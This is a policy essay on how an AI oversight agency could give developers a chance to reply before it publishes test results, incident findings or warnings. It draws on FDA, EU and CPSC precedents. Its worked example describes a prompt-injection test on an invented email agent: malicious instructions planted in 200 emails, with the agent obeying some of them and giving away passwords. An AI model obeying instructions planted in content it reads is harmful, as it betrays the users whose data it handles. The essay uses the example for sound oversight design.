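A repair period suits weaknesses inside an AI company, such as gaps in how it monitors its own agents, because customers can do little about these and publishing the details could help an attacker. A repair period is much less suitable for a flaw in a product on sale, since customers could protect themselves if they knew about it.

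The FDA uses a shorter repair period for clinical trials. The sponsors of many trials must post their results on a public website, usually within a year of collecting the main data. If results are missing, the FDA can send a private letter that gives the sponsor 30 days to post them. If the sponsor does nothing, the FDA can publish a notice of noncompliance, allow another 30 days and then seek fines that can exceed $10,000 a day. It published its first notice, to Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021.

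The FDA's private letters usually worked, but it sent few of them. Between 2013 and early 2021 it sent fewer than 60, and more than 90% of the recipients then posted their results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of 4,209 trials and had posted none for 36%, or about 1,500. Because the letters were private, outsiders could not easily see how few the FDA was sending. An agency that starts with private letters should at least publish how many it sends and how many recipients comply.

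Posting results is also easier than fixing a model, since a sponsor usually has the results already. An AI company that had failed to publish its safety framework could probably do so within 30 days, but might need much longer to make a model resist jailbreaks.

### Publishing late or without a name

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a national financial regulator that penalises someone for insider trading or market manipulation must normally publish the decision, with the name, as soon as it has told the person or company. If naming them would be disproportionate, endanger an investigation or threaten market stability, the regulator must consider delaying publication until the reason has passed or publishing without the name. It can publish nothing if neither option is enough to protect market stability, or if the measure is minor and publishing it would be disproportionate.

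The regulator must also disclose any appeal immediately and publish the result, including an annulment. Decisions stay online for at least five years, although personal data may have to be removed sooner. Under a similar rule for data protection, people who looked up Italy's fine on OpenAI would have found the annulment alongside it.

Delaying publication suits AI better than anonymity, which hides little when there are so few frontier developers. A two-week delay could let a developer fix a flaw before attackers read about it. The agency should set an end date at the start, because a developer can always ask for more time.

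### A procedure for an AI test result

To see how these ideas could work together, suppose an agency tests Courier 3, an invented AI agent that handles email and runs only on its developer's servers. The testers plant malicious instructions in 200 emails, and an automated grader concludes that Courier obeyed 54 of them, or 27%. The agency has another 100 malicious emails it has not used.

| Day | What happens |
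|---|---|
| 0 | The testers finish. They record the exact version, the settings, the prompts and the grading method. |
| 1 | The agency sends the developer its draft report, the method and the transcripts of all 54 failures. It keeps the unused emails secret. |
| 1–10 | The developer replies. It argues that in 18 of the 54 cases Courier read the malicious email but did not obey it. It adds that the testers had switched off a confirmation step that customers get by default. |
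| 11–15 | The testers reread the 18 transcripts and accept that 12 were not failures. That leaves 42 of 200, or 21%. They repeat the test with the confirmation step on, and Courier obeys 26 of 200, or 13%. |
| 16–19 | A reviewer who had no part in the test reads the draft, the reply and the six transcripts still in dispute, and agrees with the testers about all six. |
| 20 | The agency sends the developer the final text. |
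| 22 | The agency publishes both rates, with the developer's reply on the same page and a list of what changed since the first draft. |
| 40–45 | The developer releases Courier 3.1. The agency tests it on the 100 unused emails, and it obeys 4. The agency adds this result, with the date, at the top of the page. |
| A year after Courier 3 goes out of use | The agency removes the page from its current results and from search engines, and keeps a copy in an archive. |

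If the agency had published on day 0, it would have announced a failure rate twice what customers would experience with the default settings. The 21% figure still belongs in the report, because some customers will switch off the confirmation step.

The reviewer should have no ties to the developer or its competitors, and could come from another country's institute. If the reviewer disagrees with the testers, the agency should still be free to publish, as long as it also publishes the disagreement. The whole exchange is in writing, which is cheaper than a hearing. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Mathews v. Eldridge* that written exchanges are usually good enough when a dispute depends on documents.

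The main cost is the delay of three weeks. Take the earlier assumptions that one report in ten contains a serious mistake, that such a mistake costs a developer $30 million, and that a week with the draft would catch half of the mistakes. Suppose that the full procedure would catch 80%. It then prevents an average loss of

0.10 × 0.80 × $30 million = $2.4 million per report.

The first week accounts for $1.5 million of this, or about $214,000 a day. The remaining 15 days account for another $0.9 million, or $60,000 a day. If each day of delay would cost the public $100,000, the agency should give the developer the first week but not the other 15 days. If it would cost the public $500,000, the agency should not give the developer even the full first week.

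The harm from delay may decrease during the procedure, because Courier's developer can start work on a fix on day 1, when the draft arrives. The harm decreases less for an open-weight model, since users have to install the fix themselves.

The developer also learns damaging news three weeks before its customers and investors do. Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong, for example, so an employee who saw a critical draft could sell shares before publication. The agency should limit how many people at the company see the draft and record their names.

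### Other kinds of statement

Findings about incidents and breaches accuse someone of doing wrong, so they need more safeguards than a measurement. Emergencies leave time for fewer.

| Statement | Time to reply | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Incident finding | About 30 days | Everyone whom the draft blames sees the relevant passages, including companies that hosted the model. The agency can publish urgent safety facts earlier, without assigning blame. |
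| Notice of noncompliance | About 30 days to answer or comply | The notice cites the exact rule. Someone who did not investigate the case makes the decision. The page shows any appeal and its result. |
| Emergency warning | A few hours, or none | The warning names the affected version and tells people what to do. The company can reply straight afterwards, and the warning lapses after 14 days unless the agency renews it. |
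| Statement that relies on classified evidence | The same as for other statements of its kind | The company gets an unclassified summary. A reviewer with security clearance reads everything. The agency discloses that some of the evidence is secret. |

**Incident findings.** An agency has to decide how to use what a developer reports about itself. The CPSC's strict confidentiality rule for companies' own reports encourages them to come forward, but it can also keep a danger hidden for a long time. A narrower rule could keep the developer's report confidential while letting the agency publish the facts it had confirmed about the incident. The developer would still have some reason to fear reporting, but less than if the agency published the developer's internal analysis.

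**Notices of noncompliance.** A private letter before a public notice lets an honest company correct an oversight, but a cynical company can ignore the rule until a letter arrives. An agency could reserve private letters for first offences and name repeat offenders immediately. A repair period makes no sense for breaches that cannot be repaired, such as reporting an incident a month late.

An emergency warning should lapse automatically, because officials find it embarrassing to withdraw an accusation and an expiry date makes them look at the evidence again. CAISI and UK AISI had no time for a 22-day procedure before Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights, but they could have given the company a day to check the version and settings and added its fuller reply later.

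When evidence is classified, the summary given to the company can be too vague for it to answer the main accusation. A reviewer with security clearance can check the evidence, but may not know that an innocent explanation exists. Unless the danger is urgent, the agency should wait to name the company until it can disclose enough for the company to respond. Meanwhile, it can privately warn the people who defend vulnerable systems.

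### Stalling, bargaining and burying results

Developers could abuse any procedure that lets them see criticism before it is published, most easily by stalling. A developer could ask for more time, send thousands of pages of objections, or release a new version and insist that the agency start again. If the developer updated its model every three weeks and each update restarted the 22 days, the agency would never publish its criticism.

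The agency can prevent most of this with a fixed timetable. If the developer does not reply by day 10, the agency proceeds and reports that it received no reply. It grants one short extension only if the developer identifies a specific error that needs more time to check. If the developer releases a new version, the agency still publishes the old version's result on schedule. It notes that a newer version exists and includes its score if there has been time to test it.

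Congress gave companies another way to stall the CPSC by letting them sue before publication. Few do, and company losses in cases such as *Danara* may have discouraged others. For AI test results, a right to reply and a prompt correction would probably achieve most of what a lawsuit could, with less delay. A developer facing a finding of fault has a stronger reason to go to court first, because the accusation is more damaging and harder to correct with a new test.

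Bargaining over wording is harder to prevent because it can look like cooperation. Gentine writes that companies typically negotiate more agreeable wording with the CPSC or respond in the press. A small agency that needs a developer's help with its next test may agree to replace "failed" with "showed room for improvement", perhaps without noticing that it is making a concession.

The best protection is to treat disputes over facts separately from disputes over wording. The developer can ask for a correction if it supplies evidence, but objections to the tone belong in its published reply. The list of changes on day 22 discourages quiet favours because it shows readers where the agency softened a sentence at the developer's request. The agency should leave out only details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and mark each omission.

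A developer might also try to avoid publication by fixing the flaw before day 22 and arguing that nothing remains to report. The audit board would accept that argument if the flaw were in a firm's quality controls. For Courier, the agency should publish anyway, because a fix does not protect passwords that a hijacked agent has already given away, and customers need to know to change them.

The developer would still have a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Suppose a report of an unfixed flaw would cost it $30 million in lost business, and a report of a flaw fixed before publication would cost it $5 million. Fixing the flaw before publication then saves $25 million. Keeping fixed flaws secret would raise the saving to $30 million, but customers would never hear about those flaws.

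Agencies can withhold results too, for instance to protect a favoured company. A public register of tests, with a due date for each report, would make a missing report obvious. But a register could harm companies in the same way the FCA's withdrawn plan to announce investigations might have, because readers might assume that the agency tests only models it suspects. The agency could avoid this by routinely testing every frontier model, so that a listing would show only that the company had released one.

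Some developers may refuse routine tests of unreleased models if they know that the agency will publish bad results. A predictable procedure might persuade others to take part, because they would know when they could reply and what they could keep confidential. Charnock and colleagues also want a developer to publish a report after an outside assessment, setting out which recommendations it will adopt and how. A named senior employee would oversee the response and refer serious or unresolved concerns to the board. Customers could check a year later whether the developer had done what it promised.
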